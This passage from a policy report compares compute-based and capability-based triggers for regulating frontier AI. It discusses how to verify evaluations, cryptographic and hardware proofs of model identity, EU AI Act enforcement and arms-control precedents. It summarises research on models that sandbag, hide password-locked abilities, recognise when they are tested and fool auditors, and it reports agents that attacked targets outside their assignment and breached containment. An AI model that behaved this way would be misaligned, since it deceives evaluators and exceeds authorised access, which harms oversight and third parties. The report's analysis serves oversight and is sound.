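Safeguards also affect how a result should be interpreted. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its assignment, unprompted, in 29.2% of simulated runs. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. AISI's result is therefore evidence about the model itself, and about what someone could do with stolen weights or inside OpenAI, but it overstates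 what an ordinary customer can get the model to do.

A trigger that names only a benchmark and a pass mark would leave the test conditions open. If the mark were 90% on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI could truthfully report a score below it while a regulator truthfully reported one above it. The rule would have to specify the harness, the amount of computation per attempt, the treatment of cheating and the state of the safeguards, or else use the highest score from any permitted set-up.

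### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

A test also underestimates a model that deliberately does badly. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues got GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do this simply by instructing them to fail questions about dangerous subjects. The models largely kept their scores on harmless questions. The researchers also fine-tuned models to hide particular abilities unless the user supplied a password. A developer that did this could give an evaluator the exact weights it intends to deploy, and the evaluator would still not find the hidden ability without the password.

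To sandbag without instructions from anyone, a model would have to recognise that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured it with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. They asked models how likely each one was to be a test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would give a randomly chosen test a higher probability than a randomly chosen real interaction 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Both people and models found it easier to recognise tests in which the model acts as an agent, the kind that cyber evaluations rely on.

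A model's good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret if the model recognises the test, although recognising it doesn't mean the model will underperform. Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, raised this concern about the model's low rate of deception, according to Charnock and colleagues.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether evaluators would notice underperformance. A red team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A blue team could not reliably identify these using the models' answers, their internals and further training. The red team defeated tests based on answers alone by making strong models imitate a weaker one convincingly.

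After the game, the researchers found that fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, which makes it a poor detector of sandbagging. That matters less for a capability trigger, because the evaluator wants the model's best performance whatever the reason for the earlier failure. The method requires a correct demonstration, which is a problem for abilities that exceed those of the available experts. It is also uncertain how well models that a red team trained to underperform represent a model that came to underperform without deliberate training.

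For a finding that a capability is absent, sandbagging sets a limit that more testing of the same kind can't overcome. Let *e* be the chance that a capable model fails the whole test for ordinary reasons, such as bad luck or poor prompts, and *s* the chance that it sandbags successfully. The chance of missing the capability is:

s + (1 − s) × e

Suppose 10% of capable models hide the capability by sandbagging (*s*), and the evaluator fails to elicit it from 20% of the rest (*e*). The evaluator then misses 28% of capable models. More attempts and better prompts might bring *e* down to 1%, but the evaluator would still miss about 11%. Only methods aimed at sandbagging, such as fine-tuning or examining the model's internals, reduce *s*. Nobody has a well-founded estimate of *s* for current models. An evaluator can therefore report that a model did not show the capability under stated conditions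 and elicitation attempts, but not that the model lacks it.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

An evaluator who tests a model on the developer's machines usually has to trust the developer about which model it is. Research on this problem mostly concerns customers who suspect that they are getting a cheaper model than they paid for. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could do this, including smaller models, weights stored at lower precision, a shortened context, a different system prompt and less computation for reasoning. A developer that wants to stay below a capability trigger would instead want its model to seem weak, but it could use the same methods on the evaluator and keep the stronger version for its customers or staff.

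Some of these substitutions leave the weights unchanged. If the developer lowered the reasoning budget only for the evaluator, checking the weights would not reveal the change. Proof of the model's identity therefore has to cover its configuration as well as its weights.

Verification usually starts with a cryptographic commitment, a short string that the developer calculates from the weights and publishes. It can keep the weights secret, but the developer cannot later present different weights that match it. The evaluator then needs evidence that each answer came from the committed model. One low-overhead form of evidence is a fingerprint of the model's internal numbers as it writes an answer. *TOPLOC*, a method of this type, detected every changed model, prompt and precision in its tests without a false alarm, and stores only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. But the verifier has to run the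 model to check a fingerprint, and, as Song points out, a customer of a closed model has neither the weights nor the hidden prompt.

### Proof by secure hardware

A regulator that trusts its evaluator may not need more than this. But a rival state might suspect that the developer swapped the model and that the evaluator made up the score. One way to convince that state is to run the test inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner can't read or alter. The hardware signs a statement of what it ran, much as a chip could sign a statement of its location.

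*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that runs tests in a protected environment on Amazon's cloud. The developer submits an encrypted model, and the auditor submits encrypted test questions and code. The environment decrypts both, runs the test and publishes the score, with a signature that ties it to digital fingerprints of the model, questions and code. The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer can't train on the questions because it never sees them. Users can later request a signed statement that the model answering them received this score.

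They tested Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. In their summary, they report that protected processors cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as graphics chips, but the second figure is for unprotected processors. At their prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 on the protected processor and $0.12 on the graphics chip, a ratio of 48. The protected processor was also about 110 times slower than the graphics chip. They expect an overhead as low as fivefold on graphics chips with built-in protection, but in 2025 this protection did not cover several chips working together, which a frontier model would need.

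The compression also weakens the link between the test score and the model in use. The protocol lets a developer test a compressed version and deploy the full model. The hardware certifies that the compressed version was made from the full model, but the score applies only to the compressed version, which may be less capable.

All parties also have to trust the hardware vendor, which was Amazon in the prototype. This could rule out the method for a test between rival states. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from several vendors, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. Repeating the test makes the score more credible, but it also increases the risk of exposing the model and the questions, because a flaw in any one vendor's product could reveal them.

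### Cryptographic proof

A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust a vendor. The developer runs the model it committed to and produces a file proving that the calculation was correct. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the file reveals nothing about the weights. If every test question has its own proof, anyone with the questions, replies and commitment can check the proofs and recompute the score.

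Until recently, proving which model produced an output was far too slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that works with Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. It handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). For a 1,024-token request, the proof is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

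At these rates, a test of 500 questions that each fill the 1,024-token limit would take about 80 minutes to prove and 2.4 hours to check. That is practical for a regulator, even though the proofs need roughly 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally. Anthropic says possible uses include letting independent evaluators confirm that the model they tested is the one being offered, and helping regulators that allow only approved models.

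FlashProve's limits matter more for capability evaluations than its overhead. Its 1,024-token context can hold a multiple-choice question but not the record of a 32-step network attack. FlashProve also covers only deterministic output, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. Kimi K3 completed its simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and an evaluator can't measure a success rate like that if the same prompt always produces the same reply.

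The proof also applies to a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary floating-point results vary slightly with the hardware and software. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a competing system, reports that this version of Maverick chooses a different next token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% to 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. By default, each FlashProve proof covers only one output token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard.

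Sable is closer to what an evaluation needs. It covers entire replies, including random sampling, and contexts of up to 16,384 tokens. Solberg proved 4,096 tokens from the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B on one graphics chip in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. Sable uses a whole-number version of the model, which lowered benchmark scores by less than two points on two related models. However, its proofs reveal information about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model completely. A developer would reach that number after 40 tests of 500 questions each. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for open-weight models.

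Song instead tries to verify the floating-point calculation that providers run, by checking a random sample of its steps and allowing for rounding. At the default setting, a provider can get just under half of the steps wrong and still pass. If at least half are wrong, one random check misses the errors at most half the time, so the probability that 105 checks all miss them is at most 2^−105. A provider that made 2^64 attempts would have at most about a 2^−41 chance of passing. Lowering the tolerated share from a half to a tenth requires about 6.6 times as many checks for the same assurance. Song is an independent researcher. The argument that the system reveals nothing about the weights is not yet complete.

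Two other approaches reduce the work by checking less. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of layers and reached a model with 70 billion parameters, though in a single run with test settings. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the developer commit to the values inside the model and then reveal only those along a path through it. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while an earlier system took 388 seconds to produce a full proof. Each check reveals a small part of the weights and provides less evidence than a full proof.

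The table compares the main demonstrations. The overheads use different baselines, so they show only rough orders of magnitude.

| System | Largest main demonstration | Overhead or time | Are the weights hidden? | Main limit for evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware (Schnabl and colleagues) | 8 billion parameters, compressed | 48 times the cost of a graphics chip | Yes, if the hardware is sound | Trust in the vendor |
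| FlashProve (Help Net Security) | 400 billion parameters | 72 to 94 times the chip time | Yes, but not the architecture | 1,024 tokens, no random sampling |
| Sable (Solberg) | 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times the running time | No | Suited only to open weights |
| FlashProve-Next (Song) | 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds for one proof | Intended, not fully proved | Tolerates a share of wrong steps |

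Cryptographic proofs also require disclosing the test questions, which secure hardware avoids. With FlashProve, the developer sees the questions because it runs the model, and anyone checking the proof needs both the questions and the replies. For a test about biological weapons, an evaluator would have to show another government material that it might not want to share. The developer could also train its next model on the questions.

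### A jointly controlled facility

Both sides could instead bring the model and the test to a data centre that neither controls alone. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a "mutually verified data center" for confidential calculations, combined with simple monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres. Each side would inspect the building, the chips and the software before anyone loaded confidential material.

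Such a facility could in principle support much deeper testing than the proof systems. Evaluators could fine-tune the model, examine its internals and run long tasks at normal speed. Because the weights would be on site, inspectors could also use low-overhead fingerprints such as TOPLOC's, which are useless to an outsider without the model. The monitoring hardware at other sites would then have to show that the model in use was the one tested.

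Each side must trust equipment that the other could have tampered with. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists small, jointly secured clusters among the things states still have to build, and untrusted chip suppliers among the severe security problems. The test software needs access to the model, so it could also covertly send information out with the results. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping the infrastructure open to inspection and only the test content secret.

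One estimate is that rules about calculations in data centres cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. It assumes fast algorithmic progress and training spread over many small sites, so it is not a best case. But it is still a forecast about a design, whereas the secure-hardware and cryptographic prototypes exist and have measured overheads.

### A faithful test can still be inadequate

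All these methods can at best prove that a particular model gave particular answers to particular questions, and that someone added up the score correctly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise notes that states could verify that a model scores below a limit agreed in a treaty, but would still need a separate analysis of whether that limit addresses the danger.

A certified score can be valid and still understate what a model can do, as the Attestable Audits prototype shows. It certified a score of 51.4% on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Excluding answers that the scoring software couldn't read raised this to 57.4%, and Schnabl and colleagues cite 66.7% for the uncompressed model when the prompt includes five worked examples. Someone who took the certified score as the limit of the model's ability would underestimate it by at least 15 percentage points.

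A certified score can also leave out the evidence needed to judge it. The prototype releases only one combined result, to protect the questions and the model, so an outsider can't see whether the model refused, cheated or gave unreadable answers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this made the difference between 11 hours and more than 270. Releasing the transcripts would solve the problem but might expose dangerous content, so the parties may need to agree on someone who can read them in confidence.

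No proof system detects sandbagging. If a model withholds an ability, a cryptographic proof will correctly show that the committed model gave the wrong answers. Song explicitly excludes a related case, in which the model itself shortens its reasoning under the agreed prompt. A password-locked model would also pass an identity check, because its weights are the same whether or not the prompt contains the password.

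Evidence that a test is adequate has to come from elsewhere. Evaluators could run it on models known to have the ability, including some that a red team has trained to hide it, and report how many they miss. They could also have a separate team try to raise the score with other prompts, tools and fine-tuning. If that team fails after serious effort, the low score becomes more convincing, but only for the methods the team tried.

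## What does the difference mean for domestic enforcement?

Within its own jurisdiction, a regulator can order a developer to hand over records or open a model for testing, fine it if it refuses or lies, and protect employees who report violations. These powers narrow the gap between compute and capability triggers, because the regulator can compel evidence about either. Satellite images, power estimates and public tests then matter mainly for finding developers that have not come forward and for checking foreign ones that are hard to compel.

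### One model under the EU AI Act

Suppose a company in the EU plans to train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold. It has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, the notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. As with a tax return, the company declares the figure and the authority can check it later.

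The company must also keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. An annex to the Act lists what the documentation must contain, including training compute, training time and known or estimated energy consumption. For a model with systemic risk, the company must add its evaluation results. The documentation therefore contains evidence on both triggers, but the company writes all of it.

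If the AI Office doubts the file, it can use Article 91, which lets the Commission request documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). Each request must give a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The AI Office could ask for chip logs, cloud invoices and electricity bills, then do its own calculation of training compute with both formulas. A company that wanted to declare 9 × 10^24 FLOP would have to falsify all these records consistently and rely on the employees who keep them to stay silent.

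Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It must first consult a board of member state representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* explains that the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Draft procedural rules also covered inspection of the weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

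These powers could cover most of the access that a reliable capability test needs. However, Blue Note Logic's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* shows that a request for access has to state its purpose and reasons and set a deadline, so the company knows that a test is coming and roughly what it is for. A dishonest company could use the time to prepare a weaker version of the model, so the evaluators would still have to confirm that they were testing the right version.

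A company might accept the compute figure but contest the classification. The Commission can also designate models on its own initiative. After a designation, the company must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new, detailed and objective reasons.

Fines under the EU AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Even if the AI Office had only a 5% chance of detecting a false declaration, the expected fine could be €30 million, which may exceed the cost of complying. Domestic enforcement can therefore deter cheating at a detection rate far too low for a treaty between rivals.

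The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system until its owner proves compliance could hurt a company more than a fine.

### How the Commission has used its powers

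In its published answers on enforcement, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where these are not enough. It had held such dialogues for a year before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

The first formal requests for information followed within the month. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August, a Saturday. Mätzler's date is probably the better one, since he is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. One set of requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues.

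The Commission did not name the recipients at first. On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

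On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about these incidents. Virkkunen explained three days later that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. In *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, the European Commission writes that it asked for every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach affected the EU, and what the company had changed in response.

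As the gaps in these reports show, a company compelled to disclose can hand over only what it has recorded or can find out. It will usually have good records of its training compute, because it plans and pays for the chips in advance. It may have no record of capabilities that nobody tested for, or of agent actions that its monitoring missed. Disclosure orders therefore tend to produce more complete evidence about compute than about capability.

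The Commission's jurisdiction is also disputed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Lawyers whom Constantin cites say that the Act's research exemption excludes testing. But the duty to notify begins when the provider knows that a model will pass the threshold, which can be months before release. At least one duty therefore applies before a model reaches the market, though the duty to report incidents may not. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could lose access to some of the best evidence about a new model's capabilities until the company releases the model.

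Staffing is another constraint. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission names five main areas of systemic risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents
- loss of control
- cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation
- threats to fundamental rights

If testing one model in one area took four people 20 working days, a full evaluation would take 400 person-days, and evaluating the 15 leading models would take 6,000. A team of 36, each working 220 days a year, has 7,920 person-days. It could test each of these models once a year, but would have little time left to test updates or do other work. Checking the compute figures for the same 15 models would take far less work.

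Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The AI Office can also use outside experts, and has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to advise it on testing and other scientific work. Outside experts would help the office handle the number of tests, but it would still need enough staff of its own to judge the results and defend them against a company's lawyers.

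### Disputing a figure and disputing a finding

In a dispute about compute, both sides can work from the same records. Suppose a company declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the AI Office calculates 1.3 × 10^25. The company can use its logs to show that some chips were idle, or that utilisation was lower than the AI Office assumed. If they still disagree, it is probably about the counting rule, such as whether the total includes a failed run or the generation of synthetic data. A court can decide that as a question of law, and its answer will also apply to other companies.

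An outside estimate would be much weaker evidence in the same case, because the true figure could be below the threshold and still within the estimate's usual margin of error. The estimate would justify a request for information, but a regulator would need the records to impose a fine.

Experts have more room to disagree about capability. A company can object that the evaluators used tools its customers don't have, that the model had seen the questions in training, or that success in a simulation proves little about real targets. Records of the test help because the company can read exactly what the model did. If the evaluators kept the model version and the test software, either side can repeat the test. But the parties might agree on every score and still disagree about whether the scores meet the legal definition.

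The EU's definition also creates a timing problem because it measures a model against what the most advanced models can do. A model might meet the standard in July and no longer meet it by December because competitors have released better ones. A training compute total, once final, does not change when a competitor releases a model. The choice of benchmark also matters, since a company in DeepSeek's position would cite CAISI's estimate of how far V4 Pro trails the leading models, while a regulator might prefer AISI's smaller estimate.

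The presumption in the AI Act largely spares the Commission this argument. The Commission only has to show that training compute exceeded the threshold, and the company then has to show that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. Showing that a capability is absent is the hardest task in testing. It makes sense to give this task to the company, which has the best access to the model and knows how the model was trained. But the company gains from a low score, so the Commission should treat its tests with suspicion unless independent evaluators have tried to raise the score.

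The presumption does not apply to a model below the threshold. To designate it, the Commission must gather the evidence itself and justify its decision, which the company can challenge in the EU courts. One clear demonstration of a dangerous ability would be persuasive, since the company could not rebut it by pointing to failed attempts. The company could still argue that the ability does not amount to systemic risk, for instance because few people use the model.

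Compute figures could also serve as evidence in cases that involve no threshold. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that courts could use training compute as an indicator of whether harm was foreseeable. A developer that had trained one of the largest models would find it harder to claim that it could not have expected dangerous abilities, while a developer sued over a small model could argue that its low compute made the harm hard to foresee. Both arguments depend on how well compute predicts capability, so a judge would have reason to ask what the developer's own tests had found.

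### Checks through cloud providers

Erben and colleagues point out that if a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can confirm or contradict the developer's figures. "Know your customer" rules require banks to establish who their customers are. *Oversight for Frontier AI Through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar rules for companies that rent out large amounts of computing.

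A regulator can use the chip-hours on a bill to calculate a range for the training compute. A customer that rented 7 million H100-hours could have performed between 5 × 10^24 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 1.5 × 10^25 at 60%, if it trained in the 16-bit format. The regulator therefore cannot tell from the bill alone whether this customer passed the EU's threshold. A total below about 4.7 million hours would rule that out, because even 60% utilisation would not be enough. Training in the 8-bit format would halve that limit.

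Customers can also split their computing among several providers. If each provider had to report any customer that used more than 1 million H100-hours in three months, a developer that needed 7 million hours would have to spread the run over at least seven providers or false identities, which would be slow and awkward. But 1 million hours in three months is only about 460 chips running continuously, and many companies that serve popular models would use more than that. The regulator would receive a long list of customers and have to find out which of them were training. It would also have to add up the use by related companies, so customer identification matters as much as billing data.

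Article 91 lets the Commission question the company that provides the model but does not mention the company that rents out the chips. The Commission can therefore demand copies of invoices from the developer, but it might need another legal basis, or the cloud provider's cooperation, to check that they are genuine. Forging an invoice is riskier for the developer than reporting a false total, because the cloud provider named on the invoice can deny having issued it.

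The location of data centres also makes enforcement harder for Europe. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. A duty on European cloud providers would miss runs in those facilities unless the Commission could enforce it against the parent company or get help from the host country. The United States is better placed to impose such a duty because the largest cloud companies are based there.

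The check fails altogether when the developer is its own cloud provider, as Google is and as Meta was for Llama 3.1. A regulator would then have to rely on electricity readings and chip sales records, which show only the maximum compute the developer could have used.

### Whistleblowers

An employee can contradict a company's account of a model's compute or capabilities even when every document supports that account. The AI Office runs a whistleblower tool for people who work with model providers. According to Help Net Security, users can report in any EU language, stay anonymous, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. One internal message about a second, undeclared training run could be enough to justify a request for information under Article 91.

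Anonymity matters particularly for employees outside Europe. EU law cannot easily stop a company in San Francisco from dismissing an engineer. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks or violations of the law to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or suitable people within the company. It doesn't list foreign regulators, so an engineer who reported to an EU regulator could not count on the same protection.

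Independent researchers have a less direct route. The AI Office's general complaints tool excludes the duties of general-purpose model providers, so a researcher who found a dangerous ability in a public model could not use the tool to report a breach of those duties. A company that builds products on the model could complain through a separate channel, while the researcher could write to the AI Office informally or persuade the scientific panel to issue an alert. The gap is odd because outside tests of public models are one of the few sources of capability evidence that need no help from the developer.

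### State laws and the White House accord

US state laws also rely on the developer's own count of its training compute, but give regulators fewer ways to test it. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, before releasing a new model, a report that summarises its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law does not require an independent audit or give any state body the power to test a model.

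The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation and could seek the developer's records in the lawsuit. If a violation has a 5% chance of being detected, the expected penalty is at most $50,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. Publicity may deter such companies more than the fine. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the Attorney General would have a case against a developer whose internal test results contradict its published report.

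New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers have had to register since November 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Registration gives the state a list of companies to question, but a developer that wants to avoid the law can fail to register. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, SB 315, so a large developer may have to answer to three states as well as the European Commission.

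The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord applies to companies because they signed it, so nobody has to establish how large or capable their models are. An auditor with good access could learn more than California's Attorney General does from published reports. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company could ignore the auditor's findings without breaking the law.

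| Rule | Who establishes that it applies | Who can contradict this | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute presumption | The provider, by notifying the Commission | The AI Office, or the provider by rebuttal | Records, access to the model, whistleblowers |
| EU designation | The Commission | The provider, by reassessment or in court | Evaluation, user numbers, alerts from experts |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, from its own compute and revenue | The Attorney General | Published reports, whistleblowers, records sought in a lawsuit |
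| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, which must register | State authorities | The register, published protocols, incident reports |
| White House accord | The companies, by signing | Nobody needs to | An external auditor, without legal force |

### Whether compelled access is enough

Heim and Koessler considered capabilities hard to verify partly because testing requires the developer's cooperation. Supporters of capability triggers can reply that Article 92 of the EU AI Act obliges developers to cooperate. A company that refuses access faces a fine and may lose the European market, while one that complies gives the AI Office better evidence about the model's dangers than any compute total could. On this view, the law could name the capabilities that concern legislators instead of relying on compute, a proxy that grows less accurate each year.

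The European Commission is exploring even deeper access. Its *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, announced a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation, in which independent experts work inside a company for an extended period with access much like an employee's. They could see models that the company uses only internally, as well as deployment logs and incident records. They might also notice a capability that the company had not thought to test for, which no request for documents can reveal. The Commission has not settled what access evaluators would get, how to resolve disputes about the scope of their work, or when a company could redact their findings.

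Compelled access works only if the regulator knows that a model exists or is being trained, and which company to ask. This is rarely a problem for public models. Because their models were on the market, the Commission could write to more than 30 companies that had stayed out of its dialogues. A company that trains a model for its own use, or has yet to release one, gives the regulator no such evidence. A capability trigger doesn't help to find the company, since nobody outside it has tested the model. Its chips, electricity use and cloud bills might reveal it, because a training run at California's threshold costs tens of millions of dollars and needs about as much power as a small town.

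Compute records are less useful for finding a dangerous model that takes little compute to train. A company might build one by improving an existing open-weight model with a few hundred chips, which would not stand out in a cloud provider's accounts or an electricity supplier's records. The regulator would probably first hear of it from an employee, a customer or a victim. Lowering the compute threshold would bring some of these models within the law, but it would also cover many harmless ones and give a small evaluation team more work.

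Foreign companies are also harder to compel. Chinese developers have reason to comply with the Commission's requests if they want to sell in Europe, where the Commission can fine them or restrict their products. A developer that publishes its weights and has no European business or assets has much less to lose. The Commission could test the published weights and designate the model without the developer's help, but it would have to estimate the training compute from outside. It also could not recall copies that Europeans had already downloaded.

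## What does the difference mean for international agreements?

States have few of the powers over each other that a domestic regulator has over companies. The United States and China can't order each other to hand over logs or open a model for testing. Each would have to consent in advance to every check the other makes, and could later leave the agreement. Inspection is also riskier for a state than for a company, because the inspectors work for a rival that might use what they learn in a conflict.

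### The price of inspection

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because monitoring can put the inspected state at risk. A state will limit its own weapons only if it can tell whether its rival is complying. But access that reveals cheating can also reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a crisis or a war. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, the problem is worst when states can't monitor each other from outside and have to enter facilities where banned and permitted work take place together.

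Put simply, an agreement is possible only if, for both sides:

least access that exposes serious cheating ≤ most access a state will tolerate

Better sensors reduce the left side, and technology that hides secrets from inspectors raises the right side. The War on the Rocks analysis warns that progress in AI could reduce both sides at once. Better software would let inspectors detect a forbidden training run from fewer records, but also infer more from those records. A series of reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also store the records and analyse them years later, so a state has to guess what future software will find in the data it hands over today.

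Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that how readily states can limit a technology depends on how easily an outsider can distinguish prohibited uses from permitted ones, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into civilian life. Missile silos are large, fixed and distinctive. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets. This helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, although disputes over export controls and biodefence also played a part.

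War on the Rocks places computing clusters between these two cases. The table adds AI models, which are harder still.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell what is prohibited? | Civilian use | What an inspection exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Yes, by satellite | None | Little that satellites have not already shown |
| Biological plants | Rarely | Extensive | Commercial processes and biodefence work |
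| Large data centres | They can see the building, but not the work inside | Extensive | Chip numbers, bottlenecks, training methods, military work |
| AI models | Only by testing them | Extensive | Weights, methods, and the state's own offensive abilities |

Under a compute limit, the answer inspectors need is not very sensitive, because a rival gains little from learning that a run stayed below 10^24 FLOP. Most of the secrets are in the supporting evidence, which states can try to protect. Under a capability limit, the answer itself may be a military secret. If a test shows that a model can break into defended networks, the rival learns what threat it faces, and if the model fails, the rival learns that it is ahead. Secure hardware can hide the weights and the test questions, but not the result from the state that needs it. Reporting only a pass or a fail would reveal less, but it would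 still give the rival some information.

War on the Rocks proposes that any monitoring system should separate the compliance finding from everything else the equipment picks up, and let the inspected state check what the system collected and kept. It says that whether this would work against a determined government is conjecture.

### What the nuclear treaties counted

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides needed some on-site inspections. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. They also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year didn't ban underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

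An AI treaty on this model would cover large training runs in large data centres, but not small clusters or anything that can be established only by testing a model. But AI training differs from nuclear testing in two ways. A training run, unlike a nuclear explosion, does not send a signal across borders. And moving nuclear tests underground did nothing to weaken the ban on atmospheric tests, whereas an AI developer that moves to smaller clusters may eventually get the capability the treaty was meant to prevent, because training methods keep improving.

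The superpowers later capped underground tests at 150 kilotons in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the treaty as a precedent for numerical limits, which leave less room for dispute than limits described in words.

The missile treaties show how states can limit something they can count when they can't easily count what worries them. SALT I, signed in 1972, froze the number of strategic missile launchers, and the parties promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of monitoring. Satellite images showed silos but not how many warheads each missile carried, so both sides could add warheads to their missiles without exceeding the launcher limit. SALT II, which they signed in 1979 but never brought into force, addressed this with a counting rule based on tests. If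 a side had tested a type of missile with several independently targeted warheads, every launcher for that type counted as a launcher of multiple-warhead missiles, whatever it actually held.

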